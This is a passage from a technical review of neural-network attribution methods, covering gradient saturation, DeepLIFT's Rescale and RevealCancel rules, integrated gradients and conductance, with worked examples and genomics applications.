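Saturation in the final layer is the easiest kind to avoid, and avoiding it is another reason to explain the logit rather than the probability. The slope of a sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is its output probability, so at a logit of 10 the slope is only about 0.00005. Explaining the logit does not affect saturation in the hidden layers.

A hidden ReLU has zero slope when it is off. Sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent units flatten when their total input is far from zero. Hao varied a factor u that multiplies the input of the hyperbolic tangent units in the letter-pair network. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is 0.42 at 1 and less than a millionth at 8. With u = 8, gradient×input gave every letter of the string accb a score of zero, although the logit rose from 0.642 at u = 1 to 0.762 and the network classified strings exactly as before. Integrated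 gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, still gave nonzero scores at u = 64.

LRP failed on another of Hao's networks, which counts up for each a and down for each b. Whenever the count returned to zero, LRP gave every letter so far a score of zero, while gradient×input gave sensible scores. As with h above, the cause seems to be that a unit at zero has no relevance to pass on. When Hao adjusted the network so that the count returned to zero less exactly, the share of test strings with such runs of zero scores fell from 99.8% to 0.2%.

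Internal neurons can lose credit in the same way as inputs. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) considers an input x = 1, a hidden unit y = 2x and an output that follows y but cannot exceed 1. The gradient of the output with respect to y is zero, so y gets no credit, although x can only affect the output through y. (The paper writes the output as max(y, 1), but its description requires min(y, 1).)

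In the attention layers of a language model, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and a softmax turns attention scores into the weights. If one weight is close to 1, a small change in its score hardly changes it, so the gradient is small. The gradient can also vanish when no weight is near 1, because of redundancy between positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Lowering the first attention score shifts weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output remains 1. They call this attention self-repair. The output falls only if both scores drop.

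*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that the softmax gradient saturates easily. That is slightly misleading for this example, because a softmax weight responds most strongly to its own score when the weight is 0.5. The gradient vanishes because one position loses what the other gains.

### How common saturation is in trained networks

Hand-built examples show that these failures can happen, but not how often. In the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation and threshold effects were uncommon on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they used several methods to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, gradient×input did about as well as integrated gradients, which is much less prone to either problem. This evidence is indirect, since two methods can do equally well at a task and still give different scores.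 MNIST is also a very easy dataset.

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation directly in 2016, in the Inception image network. They took 30 random photographs and raised the brightness of each from black to its normal level. The score of the predicted class levelled off for all 30, and for most at about 20% of normal brightness. The logits and the activations in intermediate layers levelled off too, so the final softmax cannot be the only cause. The ReLUs alone cannot explain it either, because the logits of a ReLU network without biases rise in proportion to brightness.

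By the chain rule, the slope of such a curve at normal brightness is the sum of the gradient×input scores. A flat curve therefore means that the scores add up to almost zero, although some may be large and cancel out. For a photograph of a camera, the average size of the gradient was itself close to zero. What remained was mostly at pixels to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the probability of the correct class slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997.

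They also tested an LSTM language model on 20 passages by scaling ten words of context up from zero. All but one of the curves started near zero and ended flat. In one passage, the model gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53 after "claimed more". The gradient gave "more" a score of −0.0009, while integrated gradients gave it 0.66. The final softmax is close to its steepest at a probability of 0.53, so the flatness must come from earlier in the network. A network that predicts the activity of molecules saturated over less of the path, with curves that were flat only over the last tenth.

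Saturated gradients are not exactly zero in practice, so they can affect methods that average many gradients. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the path from baseline to input for Inception-v3 into an unsaturated part and a saturated part, where the output barely changes. The two parts produced very different scores. Integrated-gradients scores for the full path were more similar to those from the saturated part.

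In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. In the language model Pythia-12B, the estimates missed many components that had large effects. Most of these were keys and queries, the vectors from which a model computes its attention scores. The researchers recovered many of them by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

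Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on cut-offs they chose to make the cases countable, such as ignoring attention weights below 0.01. The more informative result is that lowering the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each one separately.

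Self-repair may still matter little for scoring input words. Edin and colleagues' method combines a correction for self-repair with two other changes to the gradient. They tested it by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the prediction fell. For Llama-3.2-1B on a fact-checking dataset, the result was 0.62 with all three changes, 0.60 without the self-repair correction, and 0.34 without the change to how the gradient passes through normalisation layers. The self-repair correction made a similarly small difference for most other combinations of model and dataset.

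### When zero is the right answer

One could reply that the zeros in the first table are correct, because at (1, 1) the output is not sensitive to either input and would have been the same without i_1. On this view, the mistake is to read the zero as evidence that the network ignored i_1. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which attribution method is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

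*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes an axiom called Sensitivity(a), which requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. The gradient violates this when i_1 = 2, i_2 = 0 and the baseline is all zeros. The axiom doesn't apply to the input (1, 1) with the same baseline, since two features differ, but completeness still rules out giving both a score of zero because the scores must add up to 1. If the baseline is instead (0, 1), the output is 1 at both points, and zero is the right score for i_1 even under completeness.

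Some alleged failures of the gradient are correct attributions. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) objects that the gradient of ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 2) is zero at (0, 0), even though both features affect the output elsewhere. But relative to an all-zero baseline there is nothing to attribute, because the output at that input is 0. The zero gradient misleads only someone who wants to know what a large increase in the features would do.

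Whether a zero is useful therefore depends on what one wants to know. It is useful to someone who wants to change a decision, because it shows that altering i_1 alone will have no effect. But suppose a lender's model rejects applicants based on either their ethnicity or a postcode closely associated with it. An auditor using leave-one-out could find a score of zero for both and wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

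Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad, an example from Judea Pearl. If two soldiers each fire a fatal shot, stopping only one would not save the prisoner, but stopping both would. They recommend estimating the joint effect if the change under study would alter several interacting attention scores together, and the individual effect otherwise. Their own method assumes that the change always alters the scores together. They concede that this assumption may be false and is hard to check when the change is in an early layer, because the number of paths to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.

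## DeepLIFT and the difference from a reference

DeepLIFT explains why a network's output differs from the output it gives on a reference input. The user chooses the reference, such as an all-black image, and runs the network on it to record the reference activation of every neuron. If a neuron has activation t on the actual input and t⁰ on the reference, its difference from reference is

Δt = t − t⁰

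A neuron with zero activation can therefore still receive credit if its activation on the reference was nonzero. Basic LRP doesn't compare activations with a reference, so it gave the inputs of the saturating network scores of zero.

Let C(x, t) be the part of Δt that DeepLIFT credits to a neuron x. For neurons x_1, …, x_n that together determine t, these contributions must satisfy summation-to-delta:

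Σ_i C(x_i, t) = Δt

The neurons are usually all those in one layer. Together they must be enough to compute t, and none may be redundant, because including both a layer and the layer it feeds would count the same change twice.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

The multiplier from x to t is the contribution divided by the difference from reference of x:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

The multiplier resembles a derivative, but it covers the whole change from the reference to the actual input, whereas a derivative describes a very small change at the actual input. If x is 4 above its reference value and contributes 2 to the change in t, the multiplier is 2/4 = 0.5.

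Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives do in backpropagation. If inputs x_i feed hidden neurons y_j, which feed t, then

m(x_i, t) = Σ_j m(x_i, y_j) · m(y_j, t)

Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier across two layers by this formula, so what needs proof is that summation-to-delta still holds. Multiply each m(x_i, t) by Δx_i and add up over the inputs:

- Σ_i m(x_i, t) Δx_i = Σ_i Σ_j m(x_i, y_j) m(y_j, t) Δx_i
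- Changing the order of the sums gives Σ_j m(y_j, t) · [Σ_i m(x_i, y_j) Δx_i].
- The bracket is the sum of all contributions to y_j, which is Δy_j because summation-to-delta holds for that layer.
- What remains is Σ_j m(y_j, t) Δy_j, and this is Δt because summation-to-delta holds for the layer above.

The argument works for any number of layers. It shows that the chain rule is consistent with summation-to-delta, but so are other ways of passing credit down, such as giving all the credit that reaches y_j to a single input. In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues start from the more concrete assumption that each neuron inherits credit from the neurons it feeds, in proportion to its share of their difference from reference. Dividing by Δx then gives the chain rule. The proportional division is the same as in LRP, but applied to differences instead of activations.

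With the chain rule, DeepLIFT only needs a multiplier for each step in the network. It runs one forward pass on the actual input and one on the reference, then combines the multipliers in a backward pass.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule applies to the weighted sum inside a neuron. If y = b + Σ w_i x_i, subtracting the reference value gives Δy = Σ w_i Δx_i. The bias cancels, so it receives no credit. The contribution of x_i is w_i Δx_i, and its multiplier is the weight w_i.

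The Rescale rule covers a nonlinearity y = g(x), such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. It has only one input, so summation-to-delta requires that input to get the whole of Δy, and the multiplier is

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

This ratio is the average slope of g between the reference and the actual input. As x approaches its reference, the ratio approaches the derivative, so software can use the derivative there to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, implements the rule by replacing the derivative with this ratio during the backward pass.

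For the saturating network h = ReLU(1 − i_1 − i_2), y = 1 − h, the differences from the reference (0, 0) are:

| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inside h | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, although its derivative at (1, 1) is zero. The weight from each input to the total is −1, and so is the weight from h to y. The multiplier from each input to the output is therefore (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Both inputs have risen by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, and together they account for the rise of 1 in the output. (The 2017 paper places the zero derivative between h and y, but y = 1 − h has a slope of −1 there. The flat part is the ReLU.)

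If the input is (3, 1) instead, the total falls by 4 while h still falls by 1. The ReLU's multiplier drops to 0.25, so the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The larger input gets a higher score even though either input alone would have lowered h by 1.

The threshold neuron ReLU(x − 10) works out just as simply with a reference of x = 0, where its output is zero.

| x | Output | Multiplier | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|
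| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | about 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |

The score now rises gradually with the output instead of jumping by 10 at the threshold.

The comparison with a reference solves the problem in both examples, so they show little about the Rescale rule in particular. The threshold neuron has only one input, so every complete method that uses the same reference must give these scores. In the saturating network at (1, 1), completeness and equal treatment of the two identical inputs already force scores of 0.5 each.

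When every reference activation is zero, as in a ReLU network without biases and with an all-zero reference, each difference from reference is just the activation. Rescale then gives the same scores as gradient×input and basic LRP. Koenen and Wright state this equivalence for a zero reference and nonlinearities that pass through the origin, but they omit the condition on biases. The saturating network meets their two conditions, yet Rescale gives scores of 0.5 where gradient×input gives 0.

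### Where Rescale gives one input all the credit

The smaller of two non-negative numbers can be written with a single ReLU:

min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 − ReLU(i_1 − i_2)

At (3, 1), the ReLU's input and output are both 2, so the result is 3 − 2 = 1. At the reference, (0, 0), all of these values are zero.

- The total of 2 consists of +3 from i_1 and −1 from i_2.
- The ReLU's multiplier is 2/2 = 1, so these contributions pass through unchanged.
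- The ReLU's output enters the result with a minus sign, so i_1 gets −3 and i_2 gets +1 by this route.
- The first input also reaches the result directly, which adds 3.

The scores are 0 for i_1 and 1 for i_2. At (1, 3) they are reversed, so the smaller input always gets the full score. But setting either input to zero would lower the result to zero, and a reader who saw only the first scores would wrongly conclude that i_1 had no effect on the result.

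Gradient×input gives the same scores. At (3, 1), the result doesn't respond to a small change in i_1, and the multiplier of 1 equals the ReLU's slope. Shrikumar and colleagues trace the error to an interaction that Rescale misses. The −1 from i_2 changes the ReLU's output only because i_1 pushes the total above zero. If i_1 were zero, the total would be −1 and the ReLU would output zero with or without i_2.

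### RevealCancel as a two-player Shapley value

The 2017 paper introduces a second rule for nonlinearities, RevealCancel, which is based on Shapley values. A player's Shapley value is the change in a game's payoff when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders in which the players can join one at a time. For a neural network, the players can be input features, and joining means changing from the reference value to the actual value. With n features there are 2^n combinations, too many to evaluate for a photograph.

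RevealCancel plays this game at each nonlinearity with only two players. One is the sum of all positive contributions to the neuron's total, P, and the other is the sum of all negative contributions, N. If the reference total is x⁰, the positive part of Δy is

Δy⁺ = ½ [g(x⁰ + P) − g(x⁰)] + ½ [g(x⁰ + P + N) − g(x⁰ + N)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding P before N, and the second is the effect of adding P after N. The negative part, Δy⁻, is the same formula with P and N exchanged. The two parts add up to g(x⁰ + P + N) − g(x⁰), which is Δy.

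In the min network at (3, 1), P is 3, N is −1 and the reference total is 0.

| Order | Effect of P | Effect of N |
|---|---|---|
| P first | 0 to 3, so +3 | 3 to 2, so −1 |
| N first | 0 to 2, so +2 | 0 to 0, so 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The positive part now has a multiplier of 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83, and the negative part has a multiplier of −0.5/−1 = 0.5. The first input gets 3 directly and −2.5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0.5. The second gets −(−0.5) = 0.5 through the ReLU. In general, each input gets half of the smaller value.

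Keeping the two parts apart also requires an addition to the Linear rule. At (1, 3), the ReLU outputs zero, as it does on the reference, but RevealCancel gives it a positive part of 0.5 and a negative part of −0.5. The neuron's overall difference is zero, so a multiplier of zero would satisfy summation-to-delta but discard both parts. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore split each part's weight equally between the positive and negative sides of the next neuron. Both inputs of the min network then get 0.5 at (1, 3) as well.

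The rule takes little computation. It needs four values of g at each neuron, and the two forward passes have already computed two of them, the activations g(x⁰) and g(x⁰ + P + N).

RevealCancel's scores equal the Shapley values of the inputs in the min network, but not in general. For example, ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) has an output of 2 at (2, 1) and a reference output of 0. Both contributions are positive, so RevealCancel treats them as a single player and divides the output between them in proportion to their size. The scores are 1.33 and 0.67, whereas the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because x_1 alone would raise the output to 1 and x_2 alone would leave it at 0. Over many layers, the chain rule adds further differences. Shrikumar and colleagues accordingly call DeepLIFT a fast approximation of Shapley values, citing Lundberg and Lee for the connection, but their 2017 paper gives no bound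 on the error.

### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel can give credit through a neuron whose activation does not change. For example, when the input to a neuron ReLU(x_1 − x_2 − 2) moves from a reference of (0, 0) to (3, 2), the total inside the ReLU rises from −2 to −1 and the output stays at zero. Rescale's multiplier is 0/1 = 0, so it passes nothing back. RevealCancel passes back +0.5 to x_1 and −0.5 to x_2, because the positive contribution of 3 would switch the neuron on if it came first, and the negative contribution would then switch it off.

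Whether that is useful depends on what the neuron does. If it detects a pattern and its threshold keeps random partial matches from activating it, then totals below the threshold are noise. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale in this case because it gives such inputs a score of zero. In the min network at (1, 3), the ReLU also stayed at zero, but there the scores of ±0.5 revealed the role of i_2. The arithmetic at the neuron is much the same in both cases, so the user has to choose a rule by judging what the layer is for.

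Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several activations, is a problem for both rules. Suppose two neurons have activations of 4 and 3 on the reference, and 1 and 3 on the actual input. The maximum falls from 4 to 3, but the second neuron, which now supplies it, hasn't changed. The 2016 preprint assigns the whole contribution to the neuron that supplies the maximum on the actual input, which here would mean dividing −1 by zero. The 2017 paper lists how to treat maximum operations as an open question. Koenen and Wright's software, innsight, lets users treat max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass. This avoids the division, but the attributions then describe a slightly different network.

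### Which output to explain

The sigmoid example in the first section showed why attribution methods usually explain the logit. In DeepLIFT, the problem with explaining the probability comes from summation-to-delta. The input scores must add up to the change in output, and a sigmoid can rise by at most 0.5 from a reference logit of zero. The 2017 version of the example compares the inputs (50, 0) and (100, 100). Between them, x_1 doubles and so does its score on the logit, but its score on the probability halves from 0.5 to 0.25. (The paper's text gives the output for (100, 100) as "still very close to 0", a misprint for 1.) Scores on the probability describe the probability correctly but are hard to compare between inputs, so innsight leaves out the last nonlinearity by default.

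Scores computed from logits can also mislead when there are several classes, because a softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A feature that raises all the logits equally gets a positive score for every class but doesn't change any probability. Shrikumar and colleagues correct this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all classes. Contributions of 4, 4 and 4 to three classes become 0, 0 and 0, while 5, 2 and 2 become 2, −1 and −1. For each class, the corrected scores of all the features add up to the change in that class's logit minus the average change across all logits.

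The target must be a single number, but it can be the value of a hidden neuron, and Captum can compute DeepLIFT scores for one. When a network outputs more than one number, the user must first reduce the output to one. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* uses a genomics model that predicts a grid of values showing where proteins of different sizes sit on a stretch of DNA. The paper adds up either the values in a region of the grid picked by eye or those for the whole stretch. Because these sums are different quantities, the same letter of DNA can get a different score for each.

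### Erasing pixels to change a digit

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT in 2017 on handwritten digits and simulated DNA. The digit network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected one, and classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly. They replaced pooling layers with convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time, which avoided the problem with max pooling. The reference was an all-black image, matching the digits' background.

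The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. An 8, for instance, becomes a 3 or a 6 if the right strokes are erased. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target class from its score for the original class, then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 (20% of the image). They measured how far this moved the log-odds from the original class towards the target, using 1,000 test images of the original class.

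DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds more than the other backpropagation methods did. Using Rescale instead on various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients gave comparable results with 5 and 10 steps, so more steps would probably not have helped. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, was poor at distinguishing classes. The choice of example image was fair to the other methods, since it was the image on which gradient×input or integrated gradients had achieved the largest log-odds change from 8 to 6.

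A method does well on this test if its scores predict the joint effect of returning many pixels to black. Methods with a black reference are meant to measure something close to that. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient×input all use a black reference, explicitly or implicitly, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. It doesn't show that the same ranking would hold for another reference, or for photographs, where removing an object leaves no obvious background.

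### Finding planted motifs in simulated DNA

For the DNA test, Shrikumar and colleagues generated sequences of 200 letters, drawing A and T with a probability of 0.3 each and C and G with 0.2 each. They inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into these sequences. Equal numbers of sequences contained both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither. One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether GATA1 was present, whether TAL1 was present, and whether both were. It had two convolutional layers, followed by an average over all positions and a fully connected layer.

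The reference set each letter to its background frequency at every position, so it was a mixture of letters rather than an actual sequence. Gradient×input and guided backpropagation used the same reference for a fair comparison. For each test sequence, the researchers took the five best matches to each motif and compared each match's total score with its log-odds.

They had listed criteria for good scores in advance. TAL1 should score high on its own task and low on the GATA1 task, and GATA1 should show the reverse pattern. Stronger matches should score higher. On the task that requires both motifs, both should score high, and higher still when the sequence contains both.

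Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input wrongly gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task, and its scores on the joint task failed to rise when both motifs were present. Like gradient×input, it was also subject to the threshold effect described in the previous section. Both methods could score weak matches far too high, such as CAGTTG, which appeared by chance in one sequence and differs in one letter from the TAL1 pattern CAGATG.

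The choice of DeepLIFT rule mattered on the joint task. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less, even though the sequence contained both motifs and the answer depended on both. One would expect this kind of error from the min example, since an output that requires two motifs behaves somewhat like the smaller of two numbers. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel on the fully connected layer missed no strong matches.

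But using RevealCancel in every layer added noise. The cleanest scores came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is because the convolutional neurons act as motif detectors, so the input to a detector that doesn't fire may be meaningless. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

The 2016 preprint used an earlier version of the test, in which a network had to recognise sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG. In the example shown, DeepLIFT scored both patterns highly, while gradient×input missed GATA. That version of DeepLIFT did not treat positive and negative parts separately, so its advantage over gradient×input doesn't depend on RevealCancel alone.

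The people who designed the method also designed both of the 2017 tests, and the tests reflect this in a few places. RevealCancel was built for outputs that depend on two inputs jointly, and one of the three DNA tasks has such an output. The best combination of rules also differed between the tests. Using RevealCancel throughout worked best on MNIST, while the mixture worked best on DNA, and they chose that mixture from three versions after seeing the results. Someone with a new network and no planted motifs would have had little to guide that choice. Finally, the simulation establishes which motifs determine the correct label, but a network may reach the label in another way, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with the planted answer.

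### DeepLIFT in genomics today

Genomics researchers still regularly use DeepLIFT, mostly to find which letters of a DNA sequence a model relies on. The usual alternative is in silico mutagenesis, which tries every possible substitution and runs the model each time. For a sequence of 2,114 letters, with three substitutions at each, that takes 6,342 runs. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass for each reference, and 20 references are common. The references are usually shuffled copies of the sequence that preserve how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs, and researchers average the scores over them. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* and the footprint study above both use this setting.

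*Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (Liu, Jessa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent application of DeepLIFT. The team measured 817,740 cells from 12 human fetal organs and trained networks to predict from the DNA sequence how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins. They kept 945 networks, five for each of 189 cell types, whose predictions had a median correlation of 0.78 with the measurements on chromosomes left out of training. They then used DeepLIFT to score how much every DNA letter contributed to a prediction, and TF-MoDISco to group high-scoring stretches into recurring patterns.

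This produced 508 motifs. Of these, 493 had positive scores, which suggests that they make DNA more accessible, and the rest had negative scores. A method that gives only unsigned scores could not have separated the two groups. More than half of the motifs were composites of two binding sites, and another 38 resembled nothing in existing databases. The known motifs are some evidence that the scores reflect real biology. For example, one control region for the gene of a blood protein contained two high-scoring GATA motifs, which fits the known role of GATA1 in making red blood cells. There is no such check for the unfamiliar motifs, which remain predictions. Anshul Kundaje, one of the inventors of DeepLIFT, co-wrote the paper.

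*Distinctive DNA sequence features define epigenetic longevity of inflammatory memory* follows the same steps for inflamed tissue, also using a ChromBPNet network. The preprint that introduced *ChromBPNet* compares the network's scores for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif, with scores from separate networks trained on measurements of CTCF binding. The correlation exceeded 0.89, whereas the total accessibility of a region had a correlation of −0.1 with the same binding scores. The two sets of networks learned from different experiments, so their agreement is some evidence that the scores are sound. But both sets of scores are derived from networks, and an error common to the scoring methods would not lower the correlation.

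Some teams discard findings from the scores that fail to repeat. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, which uses a close relative of DeepLIFT, drops the motif for the protein Oct4 because it did not appear reliably in networks trained on different parts of the data, and because binding experiments showed only a weak trace of the protein at the places the motif marked.

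#### Rescale has become the default

RevealCancel did best in the 2017 tests, but most of this software applies Rescale. Captum supports only Rescale, and support for RevealCancel is planned for a later release. innsight offers both, with Rescale as the default. *Tutorial A3* for tangermeme, a toolkit for DNA models, describes Rescale as the rule for all nonlinear layers. Rescale solves the problems with saturation and thresholds but not the one with min, which could matter for composite motifs, for example.

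tangermeme also makes practical use of summation-to-delta. After each run it compares the sum of the scores with the difference between the two predictions and warns the user if they don't match. In the tutorial's example the gap was about a millionth or less on an ordinary processor, and up to about 0.0005 on a graphics processor, which rounds more coarsely. A larger gap usually means that the software has mishandled a layer. It treats any operation it doesn't recognise as linear, for example, which is wrong for a new kind of nonlinearity. The check catches programming errors of this sort. It can't tell whether the credit went to the right letters, since the scores of 0 and 1 in the min example would pass it too.

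#### An outside audit

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested DeepLIFT and four other methods, none of which they had developed, on real binding sites. They first surveyed 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025, using a language model to extract the details and checking 100 papers by hand. Researchers used a single interpretation method in 86% of the papers and confirmed the results with laboratory experiments in only 2.81%. Most papers reported one to three successful examples.

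In their own test, they trained three large DNA models to predict the binding of five proteins and compared the scores with binding sites known from experiments. In each sequence, they took the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured how much of the true site it covered. On one of the models, NTv3, all five methods did reasonably well for CTCF, with a median overlap above 0.5. For GATA1, most medians were between 0.2 and 0.4, but the Categorical Jacobian, which is based on how changes at one position affect the model's predictions at others, had a median close to zero. For SP1 and TBP, whose sites lie in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, nearly all overlaps were close to zero.

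GATA1 is also the protein from the 2017 simulation. Its motif is only about six letters long, and real copies are often imperfect. The simulation surrounded the motif with random letters, while a real sequence contains the sites of other proteins and a background that may itself help the prediction. In a real sequence, a score outside the GATA1 site could therefore be an error of the method, or it could correctly show that the model relies on something else. For SP1 and TBP, masking the highest-scoring positions barely changed the predictions, whichever method had chosen them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably identified what drove those predictions. Redundancy could produce the same result, if the overall mix of letters supports the prediction across hundreds of positions.

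The five methods also disagreed with one another. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the most similar top-20 lists, with an average Jaccard similarity (the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.494. This corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20, so Zhou and colleagues understate the overlap when they read it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. Other pairs agreed much less.

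These results apply only partly to the studies above. DNABERT-2, one of the three models, is a transformer, which multiplies activations together, and neither the Linear rule nor the Rescale rule covers such products. ChromBPNet is a convolutional network, the kind of network Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT for. An audit of DeepLIFT on ChromBPNet that used real binding sites and counted failures as well as successes would be more informative for most current DeepLIFT users.

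## Integrated gradients, conductance and implementation invariance

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with its average slope between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network instead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in 2017 in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x̄ to its actual value x, and the score of feature i is

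IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average derivative along the line between them. The formula modifies gradient×input by using this average instead of the derivative at the input, and the feature's difference from the baseline instead of its value.

The saturating network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i_1 − i_2), again with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), shows what the averaging does.

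- Along the path both inputs equal α, so the total inside the ReLU is 1 − 2α.
- While α is below 0.5, the ReLU is on, and y rises at a rate of 1 with either input.
- Once α passes 0.5, the ReLU is off and both derivatives are zero.
- Each derivative averages 0.5 over the path, and each input has moved by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5.

The gradient at (1, 1) does not reflect the first half of the path, where the output's entire rise took place. Completeness follows from the chain rule. At any point on the path, multiplying each input's derivative by its distance from the baseline and adding up the products gives the rate at which the output changes with α. Integrating that rate along the path gives f(x) − f(x̄), which is 1 here.

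Rescale gave the same scores for this network, as it does for every network with a single hidden layer and a linear output. As the input moves along the line, each hidden neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so the average slope of the nonlinearity over the path equals Rescale's multiplier. In deeper networks, a neuron's weighted sum can change at a varying rate or reverse direction, so the two methods can differ. Ancona and colleagues describe Rescale as a one-step approximation of integrated gradients and found that the approximation is mostly good, especially for simple models.

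Integrated gradients also has Rescale's weakness on min(i_1, i_2). At (3, 1) it gives the second input all the credit, because that input is smaller along the whole path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either this result or the equal Shapley values. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem with products. For x_1x_2x_3 and an all-zero baseline, it gives each factor a third of the output.

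### Why a straight line

Any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete set of scores. In the saturating network, raising i_1 to 1 before raising i_2 gives i_1 a score of 1 and i_2 a score of 0, because the output has already levelled off when i_2 starts to change. Raising i_2 first reverses the scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using paths by citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing. The theorem is that only path methods always meet four requirements. Scores must be complete and must depend only on the function the network computes. A feature that the function ignores must score zero. If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

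They pick out the straight line by also requiring that two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. The straight line is then the only single path that meets every requirement, but they acknowledge that an average over several paths, such as Shapley values, can meet them all too. In the saturating network, averaging the two orders above again gives 0.5 and 0.5.

### Conductance

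Integrated gradients scores the input features. To score a hidden neuron h, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan defined conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?* as the part of the integral that flows through h:

Cond_i(h) = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i) dα

The conductance of neuron h for feature i is the part of feature i's attribution that passes through h. Summing this over all features gives the neuron's total conductance. The chain rule splits each derivative among the neurons of a layer, so their total conductances add up to f(x) − f(x̄).

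In the earlier example, the input was x = 1, the hidden unit was h = 2x and the output was min(h, 1), so the gradient with respect to h was zero. On the path from x = 0, the output equals h until α = 0.5 and stays at 1 afterwards. ∂f/∂h therefore averages 0.5 and ∂h/∂x is always 2, so the conductance of h is 1, the full change in the output.

An earlier measure, internal influence, averages ∂f/∂h alone. It gives 0.5 here because it ignores how far h moved. It can also have the wrong sign. If h = −x and the output equals h, then raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Conductance is −1, but internal influence is +1. In a network that classified the sentiment of reviews, the effect of removing a filter (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions) had an average correlation of −0.43 with internal influence and 0.88 with conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues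 traced the negative correlation to the factors that internal influence leaves out, one of which was mostly negative in that network.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested conductance on an Inception image network with 5,484 filters, using 100 photographs. When they removed filters in order of conductance, starting with the highest, the predicted class changed after 3.7 filters on average. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 photographs. But conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect of removing single filters, while the gradient multiplied by the activation had a correlation of 0.92. They call the higher correlation an artefact, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. That is a fair point, but these correlations are still no reason to prefer conductance to the simpler product.

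Their third test gives a better reason. They used each method to select filters that mattered for a class, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, average accuracy across four sets of classes was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%.

### The same integral along the neuron's own path

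Dhamdhere and colleagues limited the test to 100 photographs because their implementation of conductance scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the obstacle with a short proof. Along the path, x_i − x̄_i is the rate at which feature i changes with α. Total conductance is therefore

∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · [Σ_i (∂h/∂x_i) · (dx_i/dα)] dα

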